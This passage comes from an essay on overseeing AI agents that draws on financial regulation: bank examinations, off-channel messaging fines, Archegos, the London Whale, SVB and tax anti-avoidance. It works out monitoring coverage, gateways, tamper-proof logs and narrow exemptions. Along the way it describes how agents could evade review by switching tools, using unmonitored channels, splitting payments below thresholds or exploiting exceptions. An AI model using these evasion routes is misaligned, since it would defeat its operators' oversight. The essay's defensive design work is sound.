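Even a rule that covers every tool and sub-agent can be stricter in one place than another, because different reviewers apply it. The best financial evidence comes from American bank examinations. Banks can choose between state and national charters, and the charter determines who supervises them, so one supervisor's lower grades could reflect weaker banks rather than stricter examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a legal arrangement under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. The examinations take place every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's condition. Both supervisors grade areas such as capital, loan quality and management on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5.

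Agarwal and colleagues compared the grades that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010, and found that federal supervisors were systematically tougher. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of those to a grade of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the grade for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. The true gap is, if anything, larger, because banks started adjusting some of their figures in the two quarters before a federal examination.

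State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where they were short of money and staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that corruption, including the hope of a later job in banking, was a cause. More lenient states, where the gap between the two supervisors' grades was wider, had more bank failures. A bank whose own past grades from the two were unusually far apart was also more likely to get into severe difficulty later.

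These correlations do not prove that leniency caused the trouble, and the abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective. The sample also left out the largest banks and those already in poor condition. The difference in grading looks solid, though, and researchers still rely on it. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the rotation and state examiners' greater leniency to study the effects of strict supervision in the financial crisis. The issue is also current in policy. In a March 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that much of the new American law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value) would depend on how federal and state regulators implemented it.

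An AI agent's reviewers may be two teams of people, or a person for one tool and an AI monitor for another, and both may have the same written policy. A team that reviews its own agents near a deadline is in much the same position as a state supervisor in a year of high unemployment, and an overworked reviewer is like an understaffed state office.

An overseer can copy the research design by rotating reviewers over the same agents on a schedule fixed in advance. A quicker method is to give two reviewers the same sample of past actions without telling either what the other decided. If one would stop 20 of 200 actions and the other would stop 8, they are in effect applying different policies. The comparison cannot show which reviewer is right, so someone also has to check what the disputed actions actually did.

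### Defining an agent's actions by their effects

The example of the conduits supports basing review on what an action changes in the world. Three kinds of effect cover much of what worries operators, and each can be defined without naming a tool.

| Effect | An action needs review if, as a result, | Tools that might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | the operator has paid or owes more than a set amount | Payment tool, cloud account, an email that accepts an offer |
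| Data leaving | someone outside a named group can read something they could not read before | Email, calendar, file sharing, web form |
| Permissions changed | a person, agent or program can do something it could not do before | Account settings, software updates, starting a sub-agent |

Under these definitions, the same effect gets the same review through every tool and sub-agent, and the rule covers a new tool from the day somebody installs it. The police tip would have needed review because it let a stranger read something they could not read before. An agent cannot reduce its oversight burden by changing tools, so R_A − R_B in the switching condition is zero and the agent has no reason to take on any extra work to switch.

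This does not require the same threshold for every agent. An operator might reasonably set a lower spending limit for an agent that runs in thousands of copies, as with the payment firm that dominates its market. But the rules should treat an agent's action the same way whichever tool it uses.

Rules that attach to effects are harder to apply, because effects are harder to recognise than tool names. A monitor can read a tool's name easily and unambiguously before the action happens. The effect may depend on facts outside the request, such as who belongs to a mailing list or whether a folder is public. Some effects become clear only after the action, when it may be too late to stop them.

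Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 send data outside the company. Sixty of those go through the email tool, which the agent uses 500 times in all. A rule that sends every email to review catches those 60 but misses the other 40, and it also holds up 440 harmless emails. A monitor that looks for the effect itself, whichever tool the agent uses, might catch 90 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless actions, it produces 198 false alarms, fewer than the email rule. At 10% it produces 990, and reviewers may well start approving actions without reading them. Whether the effect-based rule is practical therefore depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which an operator should measure on its own agents before relying on the rule.

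The two rules also perform differently when the agent switches tools. If it sends calendar invitations instead of the 60 external emails, the email rule catches none of them, while the effect monitor should still catch about 90%, provided its misses are spread across tools. If the monitor reliably overlooks calendar invitations, they go unreviewed, just as they do under the email rule. An overall accuracy figure will not reveal this, so the overseer needs the miss rate for each tool.

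Operators can avoid some of the guesswork by checking effects where they happen. Whatever tool an agent uses, a payment has to leave an account, data has to cross the edge of a network and a new permission has to appear in the system that stores permissions. Checks at these points do not need to interpret the agent's request. They work less well for effects that leave no such trace, like a promise in an email that commits the company to a purchase next month. For those, the operator still needs a monitor that reads the message, and it will sometimes be wrong. When the monitor cannot tell what an action will do, the cautious default is to hold the action for a person to review, at least for agents that could spend a lot or reach confidential data.

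## Finding unmonitored channels and adding up activity across them

A rule about effects does nothing on an unmonitored channel. Overseers usually know which channels they review but may be much less sure which others an agent can reach. Even on reviewed channels, a large amount of activity can go unnoticed if each reviewer sees only a small part of it. Both problems have surprised financial firms and their regulators.

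### Taking an inventory of channels

An inventory starts with a list of every channel the agent can use. The permissions file records only what somebody meant to allow. In Anthropic's July incidents, for example, a misconfiguration left an internet connection open. Whoever compiles the list should therefore also check the passwords and keys issued to the agent, the software on its machine and the destinations in the network's traffic records. The list should include other agents, and shared places where one agent can leave something for another to read.

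For each channel, the overseer then needs an estimate of total traffic from a source that does not depend on the monitor, such as a mail server's message count or the payments listed on a bank statement. Coverage is the monitor's count divided by this independent count. The monitor's own log omits whatever the monitor missed, so coverage calculated from it is always 100%. Here is one week at an imaginary company.

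| Channel | Independent count | Source of that count | Monitor's count | Coverage | Unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 40,000 | Cloud provider's records | 36,000 | 90% | 4,000 |
| Email | 10,000 | Mail server | 9,900 | 99% | 100 |
| Calendar invitations | 1,000 | Calendar service | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Payments | 200 | Bank statement | 150 | 75% | 50 |

The overall coverage figure of about 90% hides the fact that no calendar invitations are monitored. An average would also have hidden the difference in coverage between OpenAI's two internal channels.

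The overseer should rank the gaps by how much harm each could allow. Payments have the fewest unseen actions, but if one payment can lose $20,000, the 50 unseen ones could cost the company up to $1 million a week, so that gap probably comes first. Calendar invitations might come second, since they can carry confidential data to outsiders. The 4,000 unseen runs of code could come last if they all ran on an isolated machine, though somebody should check that it is isolated.

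The company should then assign each gap to a named person, who will close it by a set date or explain in writing why it can stay open. It should repeat the inventory whenever it adds a tool.

### Coverage of actions and coverage of harm

Coverage is the share of all actions that a monitor sees. Most actions are harmless, so a monitor with high coverage can still miss a large share of the harmful ones. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and the monitor sees 95% of them. If one in 1,000 of the actions it sees is harmful, and one in 100 of those it doesn't see, then there are 95 harmful actions in the first group and 50 in the second. The monitor therefore sees 95 of 145 harmful actions, or about 66%.

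In general, if c is coverage and harmful actions are k times as common where the monitor cannot see,

share of harmful actions seen = c / (c + k(1 − c))

With 95% coverage, the share falls to half when k is 19 and to 28% when k is 50. These figures are upper limits on what the monitor catches. In the original example, a monitor that detects 90% of the harmful actions it covers catches 59% of all harmful actions.

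Drift and deliberate avoidance are both reasons to expect k above 1. Closing part of a gap can also raise k. If coverage rises to 99% but the same 50 harmful actions all occur in the remaining 1%, k rises to 50 and the monitor still sees only about 66% of harmful actions.

Reviewing a random sample of the unmonitored actions gives an estimate of k. Suppose five out of 500 turn out to be harmful, a rate of 1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. If the rate on the monitored side is 0.1%, the monitor sees between 45% and 85% of harmful actions. Even if the sample contained no harmful actions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, in which case the monitor would see 76% of them.

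### Off-channel messages at American financial firms

American regulators found such a gap by sampling. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep all communications relating to their "business as such". According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, that phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and nobody has ever defined it. Many employees discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, and their firms did not keep most of those messages. The trade magazine Chief Investment Officer reports that supervisors and senior executives were among these employees.

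During the SEC's investigation, firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of staff, as Funds Society's *SEC Charges 16 Wall Street Firms with Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* describes. According to the law firm Reed Smith, in many instances nearly everyone sampled had used an unapproved channel at least sometimes. The firms could not have measured this by reviewing their own archives.

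JPMorgan paid the first large penalty, $200 million, in December 2021. In September 2022, the SEC fined 16 firms $1.1 billion and the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, fined 11 institutions $710 million, bringing the total to $2.01 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022). The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties for its whole campaign. Adding the CFTC's penalties up to September 2022 brings the total to about $3.1 billion.

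The campaign ended with the change of administration. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) reports that the SEC announced its last group of settlements in January 2025 and had brought no similar action since. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Uyeda said that the agency would no longer prioritise cases about off-channel messages alone (Nicodemus, 2026). A month later the SEC (2026) wrote that it had identified "no direct investor harm" in the earlier cases and had misallocated its resources by bringing them.

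The rule remained in force. The SEC had continued to pursue a record-keeping charge against the broker-dealer Arete Wealth Management, and in February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss it, observing that "the rules say what they say". FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, fined another firm $750,000 early in 2026. The SEC's agenda for October 2026 included a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

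Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* reports that the fines boosted firms' efforts to keep records. But the total amount of fines doesn't show what share of business messages firms now capture, and the fines could not recover messages that nobody had kept. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during the campaign, said that its investigators had probably been deprived of evidence. The finding of no direct harm is therefore hard to assess, because some of the evidence of harm would have been in the missing messages.

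In the Arete case, the SEC alleges that the firm's representatives used text messages to conceal their sales of an investment that turned out to be a fraud, but the judge dismissed one of the fraud theories based on that concealment.

The fines also left firms unsure what they had to keep. Two commissioners, Uyeda and Hester Peirce, doubted in 2024 that firms had "an achievable path to compliance". SIFMA, the industry's main trade group, asked the SEC in its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) to exclude emojis and messages such as "I am running late". ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Working on Off-Channel Communications, E-Delivery Rules* (2026) describes a congressional hearing at which a congressman raised reports that the SEC itself had erased nearly a year of Gensler's text messages.

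Arete had a policy against texting, and the judge noted that its representatives knew about it. But a written ban does not let a monitor see the banned channel. In the switching condition, the fines raised the expected cost of the unapproved route, an effect that will probably fade as firms stop expecting fines. Someone who runs AI agents can do better than a fine by blocking the channel or connecting it to the monitor.

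### Archegos and its many banks

The gap in oversight of Archegos Capital Management was different because several banks each monitored part of its activity, but nobody monitored all of it. Archegos was a family office, a firm that manages one family's wealth. Because family offices generally raise no money from outsiders, US rules exempted Archegos from the confidential reports that hedge funds file about their strategies and holdings. The exemption depended on whose money the firm managed, regardless of how much its failure could cost its lenders.

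Archegos also made its bets mainly through total-return swaps, the contracts that foreign investors used to avoid the dividend tax. An investor who owned more than 5% of an American company's shares had to disclose it, but swaps on those shares did not count toward the 5%. The bank on the other side of a swap usually bought the shares to protect itself, so the public filings showed the bank's holding and left out Archegos. Swaps also required little money up front. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), an analysis by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, gives the example of a client who puts down a 20% deposit of €100 million and gets exposure to €500 million of shares.

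Archegos had swaps with at least ten counterparties, each of which could see little or nothing of its deals with the others, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*. The SEC (2022) alleged in its complaint that the firm's exposure grew from $10 billion in March 2020 to a peak of $160 billion a year later. By the end of March 2021, Archegos held more than half the shares of five companies, counting its shares and swaps together, according to SEC figures cited by ESMA.

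In the week of 22 March, several of these shares fell sharply and the banks demanded more cash. On the evening of 25 March, Archegos told them that it had $120 billion of exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. It defaulted the next day. The banks sold the shares they had bought as protection, which pushed prices down further, and those that sold more slowly tended to lose more. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion.

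The SEC alleged that Archegos repeatedly misled the banks about its positions, so they might not have learned its true total by asking. A jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, on ten criminal charges, and he received an 18-year sentence, as South China Morning Post's *Archegos founder Bill Hwang sentenced to 18 years in prison* reports.

Knowing Archegos's total positions across all banks would not necessarily have prevented Credit Suisse's losses. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a committee of its directors, concludes that staff had ample information and failed to act on it. By August 2020, one measure of the bank's potential loss on Archegos had reached almost $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. In February 2021, a risk analyst worried that Archegos held the same positions at other banks. When the risk department suggested demanding another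 $1 billion from Archegos, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Neither of the division's two heads believed that he "owned" the American swaps business, which is a good reason for an inventory of gaps to name one person responsible for each.

### Adding up positions and deposits

Some of the data needed to calculate Archegos's total exposure already existed. Under the EU's derivatives rules, its European banks had to report their trades with it to central databases, so the data did not depend on what Archegos chose to disclose. After the collapse, ESMA used those reports to show that Archegos's exposure to banks in the European Economic Area had risen by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Five stocks made up 80% of its bets on rising prices.

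The Bank of England's *Shining a light on hidden leverage* (2025) describes how staff now use similar data, about 100 million rows a day. A tool plots the size of each firm's exposure against its growth over three months and marks firms whose exposure is both large and growing quickly. Staff can also measure how a firm has divided a position among its banks by squaring each bank's share and adding the results. A position held entirely at one bank scores 1, and a position split equally among ten scores 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. A low score is a reason to look further, though it may just mean that the firm is sensibly spreading its risk.

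These totals also have gaps. The Bank of England sees only trades that involve a British counterparty, so it may miss holdings elsewhere that offset a risk. ESMA could no longer see much of Archegos's activity after the end of 2020, when British banks stopped reporting to the EU system because of Brexit. One firm can also trade through several subsidiaries, each with its own identifier. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, says in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that regulators therefore need to know "Who Owns Whom" as well as each entity's identity.

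The United States began requiring reports of swaps like Archegos's in November 2021, more than seven months after the default. The SEC also proposed requiring public disclosure of large swap positions together with related holdings, according to the investment managers' association AIMA. The SEC withdrew that proposal in June 2025 (Free Writings, 2025).

A much older American rule requires banks to add up a customer's cash deposits. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer could stay under that figure by making several smaller deposits. The rule therefore treats a person's cash deposits at one bank on one business day as a single transaction, if the bank knows they are that person's. Twelve deposits of $9,000 in one day count as $108,000, so the bank must report them.

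The daily total would miss twelve deposits made on twelve different days, or at twelve different banks, because each would stay below $10,000. American law partly closes this gap by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, and by requiring banks to report suspicious patterns. Unlike the daily total, which only requires adding up transactions, these measures depend on someone noticing the pattern or proving intent.

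### Checks, logs and totals for agents

The most thorough remedy for unmonitored channels is to block any agent action that has not passed a check. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called this principle "complete mediation". It requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

The usual way to apply this to an AI agent is a gateway, a program that stands between the agent and everything it can affect. The gateway, not the agent, holds the passwords and keys, and the network blocks any connection that does not go through the gateway. If somebody installs a new tool and forgets to connect it to the gateway, the tool does not work, and a user will probably complain. Without a gateway, the tool would work and nobody would learn that it was unmonitored.

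Software has to do most of the checking. If an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and a person spends two seconds on each, reviewing one day's actions takes about 56 hours. The gateway can approve routine actions automatically and hold a small number for a person. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against reusing earlier approvals to save time, because the permissions may have changed since. A gateway that approved sharing a folder in the morning should check again in the afternoon, in case somebody has given an outsider access to the folder.

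Complete mediation guarantees that every action is checked, but the check may be wrong. The gateway also cannot count traffic that goes around it, so the overseer has to compare the gateway's log with independent counts. If the bank statement lists 200 payments and the log has 198, the overseer should find the two that are missing from the log.

That comparison is useful only if the agent cannot alter the log. The gateway should write the log and store it under an account the agent cannot use, much as Archegos's banks, not Archegos, reported its trades. Each entry can carry a number and a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so deleting or editing an entry breaks the sequence. The overseer should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere. Otherwise, anyone who gained control of the log could rewrite the whole sequence so that the fingerprints still matched.

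Totals need to cover all of an operator's sessions and every copy of an agent. A limit of $500 per session resets each time a session starts, so twelve sessions could spend $450 each, or $5,400 in total, without exceeding it. A $1,000 limit on the operator's total spending over the past 30 days would stop the spending in the third session. Unlike sub-agents, copies may have no parent agent in common, because separate employees may have started them for unrelated tasks. A register that links every copy and account to the operator responsible would deal with this, like the ownership records that ISDA wants for companies.

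Copies that run at the same time can also overspend. Suppose $450 of a shared $500 limit has been spent and ten copies each want to spend $50. If all ten check the total before any of the payments is recorded, each finds $50 left, and the total reaches $950. The gateway can prevent this by reserving the money when it approves a payment and releasing it if the payment fails.

Limits on total data released are harder to set than limits on total spending. An agent that sends 20 customer records to each of 50 outside addresses has released 1,000 records, which could be a leak or routine customer service. Flagging the activity for review is probably the better response, while a spending limit can simply stop further payments. In either case, someone has to decide in advance what happens when a total passes its limit and who may allow an exception. Credit Suisse staff spent most of a year discussing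 why Archegos was above the bank's limits.

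## Writing exemptions that stay narrow

Operators grant exemptions because full review delays useful work. Suppose human review of an agent action costs $2, one action in 10,000 would cause a $5,000 loss, and the reviewer would catch 80% of the harmful actions. Each review then prevents an expected loss of $0.40 (0.0001 × $5,000 × 0.8), so exempting such actions saves the operator $1.60 per action on average.

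The calculation assumes that the mix of actions stays the same after the operator grants the exemption. If other work moves into the exempt category and the share of harmful actions rises above one in 2,000, review becomes worthwhile again. Financial exemptions have often widened in this way, as the family office exemption that covered Archegos did.

### Hedges at JPMorgan

A hedge is a position that gains value when another of its owner's holdings loses value. A true hedge lowers risk, so regulators and risk managers tend to treat hedges leniently, which gives firms an incentive to call their positions hedges. In the 2012 "London Whale" case, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that it had described as a hedge.

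Credit derivatives work like insurance on borrowers. The buyer pays the seller a regular fee, and the seller pays the buyer if the borrowers default. A bank with many loans can hedge them by buying this protection, and the portfolio at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office began as such a hedge. Around the end of 2011, managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Closing the existing positions would have been expensive, so the traders sold protection to offset what they had bought.

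Between the end of 2011 and the end of March 2012, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. By then it would, on balance, lose money when borrowers got into trouble, just as the bank's loans would. If the loans lose $100 million, a hedge that gains $20 million reduces the total loss to $80 million, while a supposed hedge that loses $20 million increases it to $120 million.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the bank had no proper record of which assets the portfolio hedged, how staff had chosen its size or whether they had tested that it worked. The office exceeded the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January it also adopted a new model that halved its estimate of its daily risk, from $132 million to $66 million.

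The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bans most trading by banks for their own profit but exempts hedging. Regulators were still writing the details when JPMorgan's losses came to light. Their final version, in December 2013, required a hedge to "demonstrably" reduce specific, identifiable risks from the bank's holdings, so a bank could not justify a trade by general worry about the economy. Banks had to analyse how closely the hedge and the holdings moved together, and to keep checking afterwards. When one desk hedged another desk's risk, it had to write down why.

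In 2019 the regulators dropped the word "demonstrably" and stopped requiring the analysis, which banks had called slow and costly. Banks must still design a hedge to reduce a specific risk. An examiner can check the design from paperwork, but checking the effect takes data on how the positions moved. JPMorgan's portfolio would have been much harder to justify under a test of effect than under a test of design.

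Suppose a coding agent may restart a server without approval to fix a fault. If the agent only has to enter "fixing a fault" in a log, the exemption covers any restart. The agent's operator could instead have the gateway look for an open fault report before the restart and check afterwards whether the fault is gone.

### Size thresholds and Silicon Valley Bank

A size threshold exempts every firm below it. Regulators use asset size because the damage from a bank's failure generally grows with it, although the Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored* notes that the threshold chosen can be subjective. The Dodd-Frank Act originally applied its stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.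 In 2019 regulators divided large banks into four categories, with requirements that rise in steps.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. It entered the lightest of the four categories only after its average assets over four quarters had passed $100 billion, and its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. It was exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Its bonds lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day.

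Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had done too little about those they did identify. Its remaining finding was that a shift in supervisory policy had impeded supervision by "reducing standards", among other things (Barr's covering letter, quoted in bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*).

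The review estimated that, under the earlier liquidity rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. However, Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's assessment that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

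Critics thought this still put too much blame on the 2018 law. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* identifies inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises as the missing cause. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that supervisors already had considerable powers and needed to focus them on core financial risks. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general criticises the supervisory staff more heavily and blames the looser framework for weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

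The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, so one more warning might have achieved little. But the old liquidity rule would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. The exemption probably weakened the bank without being the main reason it failed.

The bank also nearly tripled in size in two years, too fast for its requirements to keep up. Use of an agent can grow even faster. If an operator exempts a pilot project with fewer than 100 users, software should check the number of users every day and end the exemption when it reaches 100.

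After the failure, Barr promised to revisit the rules for banks above $100 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). But bank associations have now asked the Federal Reserve to raise the thresholds in line with growth and inflation since 2019, and to index them from now on, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports. An analysis in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* lists Deutsche Bank USA and American Express among the banks that would benefit most if the thresholds were updated for economic growth.

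### Banks that stay just below a threshold

Firms also limit their growth to keep an exemption. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes a reform of the Community Reinvestment Act, a law on how well banks serve their local areas, that gave lighter treatment to banks with less than $250 million in assets. Banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in 1994 then cut their asset growth by 4.4 percentage points. The threshold is the likely cause, because the slowdown began in 1995, as soon as the reform was in place, with no such trend before it.

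The clearest evidence that size thresholds affect bank growth comes from cases where the thresholds changed. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) studied American banks from 2016 to 2023. After regulators removed the $50 billion threshold, fewer banks clustered just below it, and new clusters appeared just below $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks still grew past the new thresholds, so the thresholds discouraged growth but did not stop it.

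Clustering can also show how costly a rule is. Suppose a bank earns 1% a year on its assets and would otherwise grow to $10.3 billion, but stops at $10 billion to avoid stricter rules. It gives up about $3 million a year, so it must expect the rules to cost at least that much. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) applies a model based on this principle to the Dodd-Frank Act. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, it estimates the cost at 0.52% of annual profits, or $4.16 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. That is substantial but much lower than most survey estimates, which rely on what banks say about their own costs. An overseer should probably treat a team's complaints about slow reviews with similar caution, and look at how far the team goes to avoid the reviews.

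Some firms split up an activity to stay below an exemption's size threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act caps the fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets earn when customers pay by debit card. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), financial technology companies keep the higher fees by working with partner banks that each stay below $10 billion. Congress never indexed the threshold, so the cap now covers about 130 institutions, up from about 80 at the start, and the exemption has narrowed without anyone deciding that it should.

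An overseer can look for clusters just below an exemption limit in an agent's records. Suppose payments below $500 are exempt, and an agent makes about 30 payments in each $10 band from $400 to $490 but 90 between $490 and $500. The roughly 60 extra payments need an explanation. The agent may be splitting purchases, or a supplier may charge $495.

### Precise rules and broad standards

The operator also has to decide how precisely to word an exemption. An exemption for "payments below $500" is a rule, because its content is settled before anyone acts, while one for "payments that are reasonable for the task" is a standard, because a reviewer decides afterwards what it means. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to interpret and apply in each case.

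It follows that rules suit frequent conduct. Suppose a rule costs $10,000 to write and $1 to apply, and a standard costs $1,000 to write and $10 to apply. For n actions, the two cost the same when

10,000 + n = 1,000 + 10n

which gives n = 1,000. An agent may take that many actions in an hour, so rules should govern most of its routine work. A standard makes more sense for an action that might happen twice a year.

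Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be simple, like a single spending limit, or detailed, with a different limit for each supplier and type of purchase. An operator whose rule lets through the wrong payments can therefore write a more detailed rule instead of switching to a standard.

The tax scholar David Weisbach pointed out that a tax authority may sensibly write no rule for a rare transaction, but if the existing rules undertax it, planners will find it and it will become common. An agent that retries refused requests could similarly end up using a rare exception regularly. One remedy is to keep the precise rule and add a standard that can override it when somebody exploits its wording.

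### Economic substance and the disclosure of tax schemes

Anti-avoidance rules keep tax exemptions narrow by judging an arrangement by its substance or purpose, even when its form satisfies the letter of the law. American courts developed one such rule, the economic substance doctrine, over several decades, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than reducing that tax.

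The doctrine can be difficult to apply. In 1992 the computer maker Compaq bought shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum just before a dividend and resold them within about an hour. It received a dividend of $22.55 million, from which the Netherlands withheld $3.38 million in tax. It lost $20.65 million on the resale, including costs. The deal gave Compaq a credit for the Dutch tax and a loss that it could set against other gains.

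The US Tax Court counted the Dutch tax as a cost, found that Compaq had lost about $1.5 million before American tax, and ruled that the deal had no economic substance. In 2001 an appeals court accepted the same facts but measured economic substance without deducting the Dutch tax, found a profit of about $1.9 million, and ruled for Compaq.

The 2010 law added a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer had not disclosed the relevant facts, and allowed no defence of reasonable cause. Even the higher penalty is a weak deterrent when challenges are rare. Ignoring fees, a scheme that saves $1 million in tax is profitable on average unless the chance p of being challenged and losing exceeds 71%, where (1 − p) × $1 million equals p × $0.4 million.

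Congress's tax staff expected the law to raise $4.5 billion over ten years, but it is hard to know how many schemes it deterred. For about a decade, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) required examiners to get a senior executive's approval before using the doctrine, until it relaxed the rule in 2022. Critics object that taxpayers cannot tell in advance which deals are safe. The IRS has refused to publish a general list of safe deals, presumably because planners would design schemes to fit it.

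Mandatory disclosure takes a different approach. Since 2004, people who promote certain tax schemes in the United Kingdom have had to report them to the tax authority soon after offering them. The authority gives each scheme a number, which users put on their tax returns. The UK's National Audit Office reported in 2012 that these disclosures had helped the government change the law to close off more than £12 billion of avoidance opportunities. But promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and the authority had about 41,000 open avoidance cases. Disclosure had evidently done more to help the government change the law than to deter avoidance.

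Both tools could help with AI agents. An operator could add to every exemption a standard that excludes actions whose main effect lies outside the exemption's stated purpose. Uncertainty about what qualifies should be less of a problem than in tax, because an agent that is unsure can ask a person before acting and usually get an answer the same day. If it has to ask often, though, the exemption saves little time, and the operator needs a more precise rule. For disclosure, the operator can give each exemption a reference number, which the gateway attaches to every action that uses the exemption.

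### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals have a stronger reason than most organisations to allow exceptions. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may urgently need a record that the doctor cannot normally open. Many hospitals therefore have a "break-the-glass" function, which lets staff open the record after giving a reason. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, warn that wrongly blocking access could lead to deaths.

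*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital records system with this kind of exception. Staff used it so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered it an exception. Yeng and colleagues give rounded figures for Norway: staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through self-authorised access, and about 45% of users had used it. The reasons staff entered were often uninformative or came from a preset list, and the log was huge, so it was infeasible to search for misuse.

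Much of the use may have been ordinary work that the permissions had failed to anticipate, and the figures do not show that staff were snooping. Rostad and Edsberg found that they could use the more informative reasons as starting points for meeting the same needs without an exception. JPMorgan's managers needed to stop calling the portfolio a hedge, but a hospital in this position may need to widen its normal permissions. Staff would then need exceptions only for real emergencies, which would be rare enough for someone to review.

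Reviewing everything afterwards is rarely possible. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million access records in one week. A person would need about 11,000 hours to read them at ten seconds each. The paper proposes that software first look for an explanation of each access, so that people examine only the unexplained ones. If the software explained 95% of the accesses, reading the rest would still take about 560 hours, a week's work for 14 full-time staff.

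A newer design reduces what each exception allows. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes an emergency override in which the system issues a signed digital token specifying which parts of a record the user may see and for how long. A separate program enforces both limits. In an emergency, an AI agent's gateway could issue a similar token, for example to let the agent read one customer's file for 15 minutes.

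### A checklist and a worked example

An exemption for an agent should have seven features, and the operator should write them down before the exemption takes effect. The table applies them to an imaginary online shop. A person normally has to approve every refund that the shop's customer service agent proposes, but the shop wants to exempt small refunds for late parcels. Over the past three months, staff approved 140, 150 and 160 of these per month, for $30 on average.

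| Feature | Terms of the refund exemption |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To compensate customers whose parcels arrived more than three days late, according to the carrier's records |
| Cap | $50 per refund, and 200 refunds or $6,000 a month across all copies of the agent, whichever comes first |
| Expiry date | Ends after 90 days unless somebody renews it |
| Logging | The gateway records the amount, the parcel number and the exemption's reference number |
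| Later review | A person checks a random 20 refunds each month against the carrier's records |
| Approval by someone other than the agent | The finance manager grants and renews it |
| Alarm when use grows | The gateway alerts the finance manager if use over any ten days reaches 100 refunds, twice the usual number |

The monthly cap of $6,000 leaves room for a third more refunds than the shop usually makes, and it is also the most the shop can lose to wrongful refunds in a month. Without the cap, 1,000 wrongful refunds of $50 would cost $50,000.

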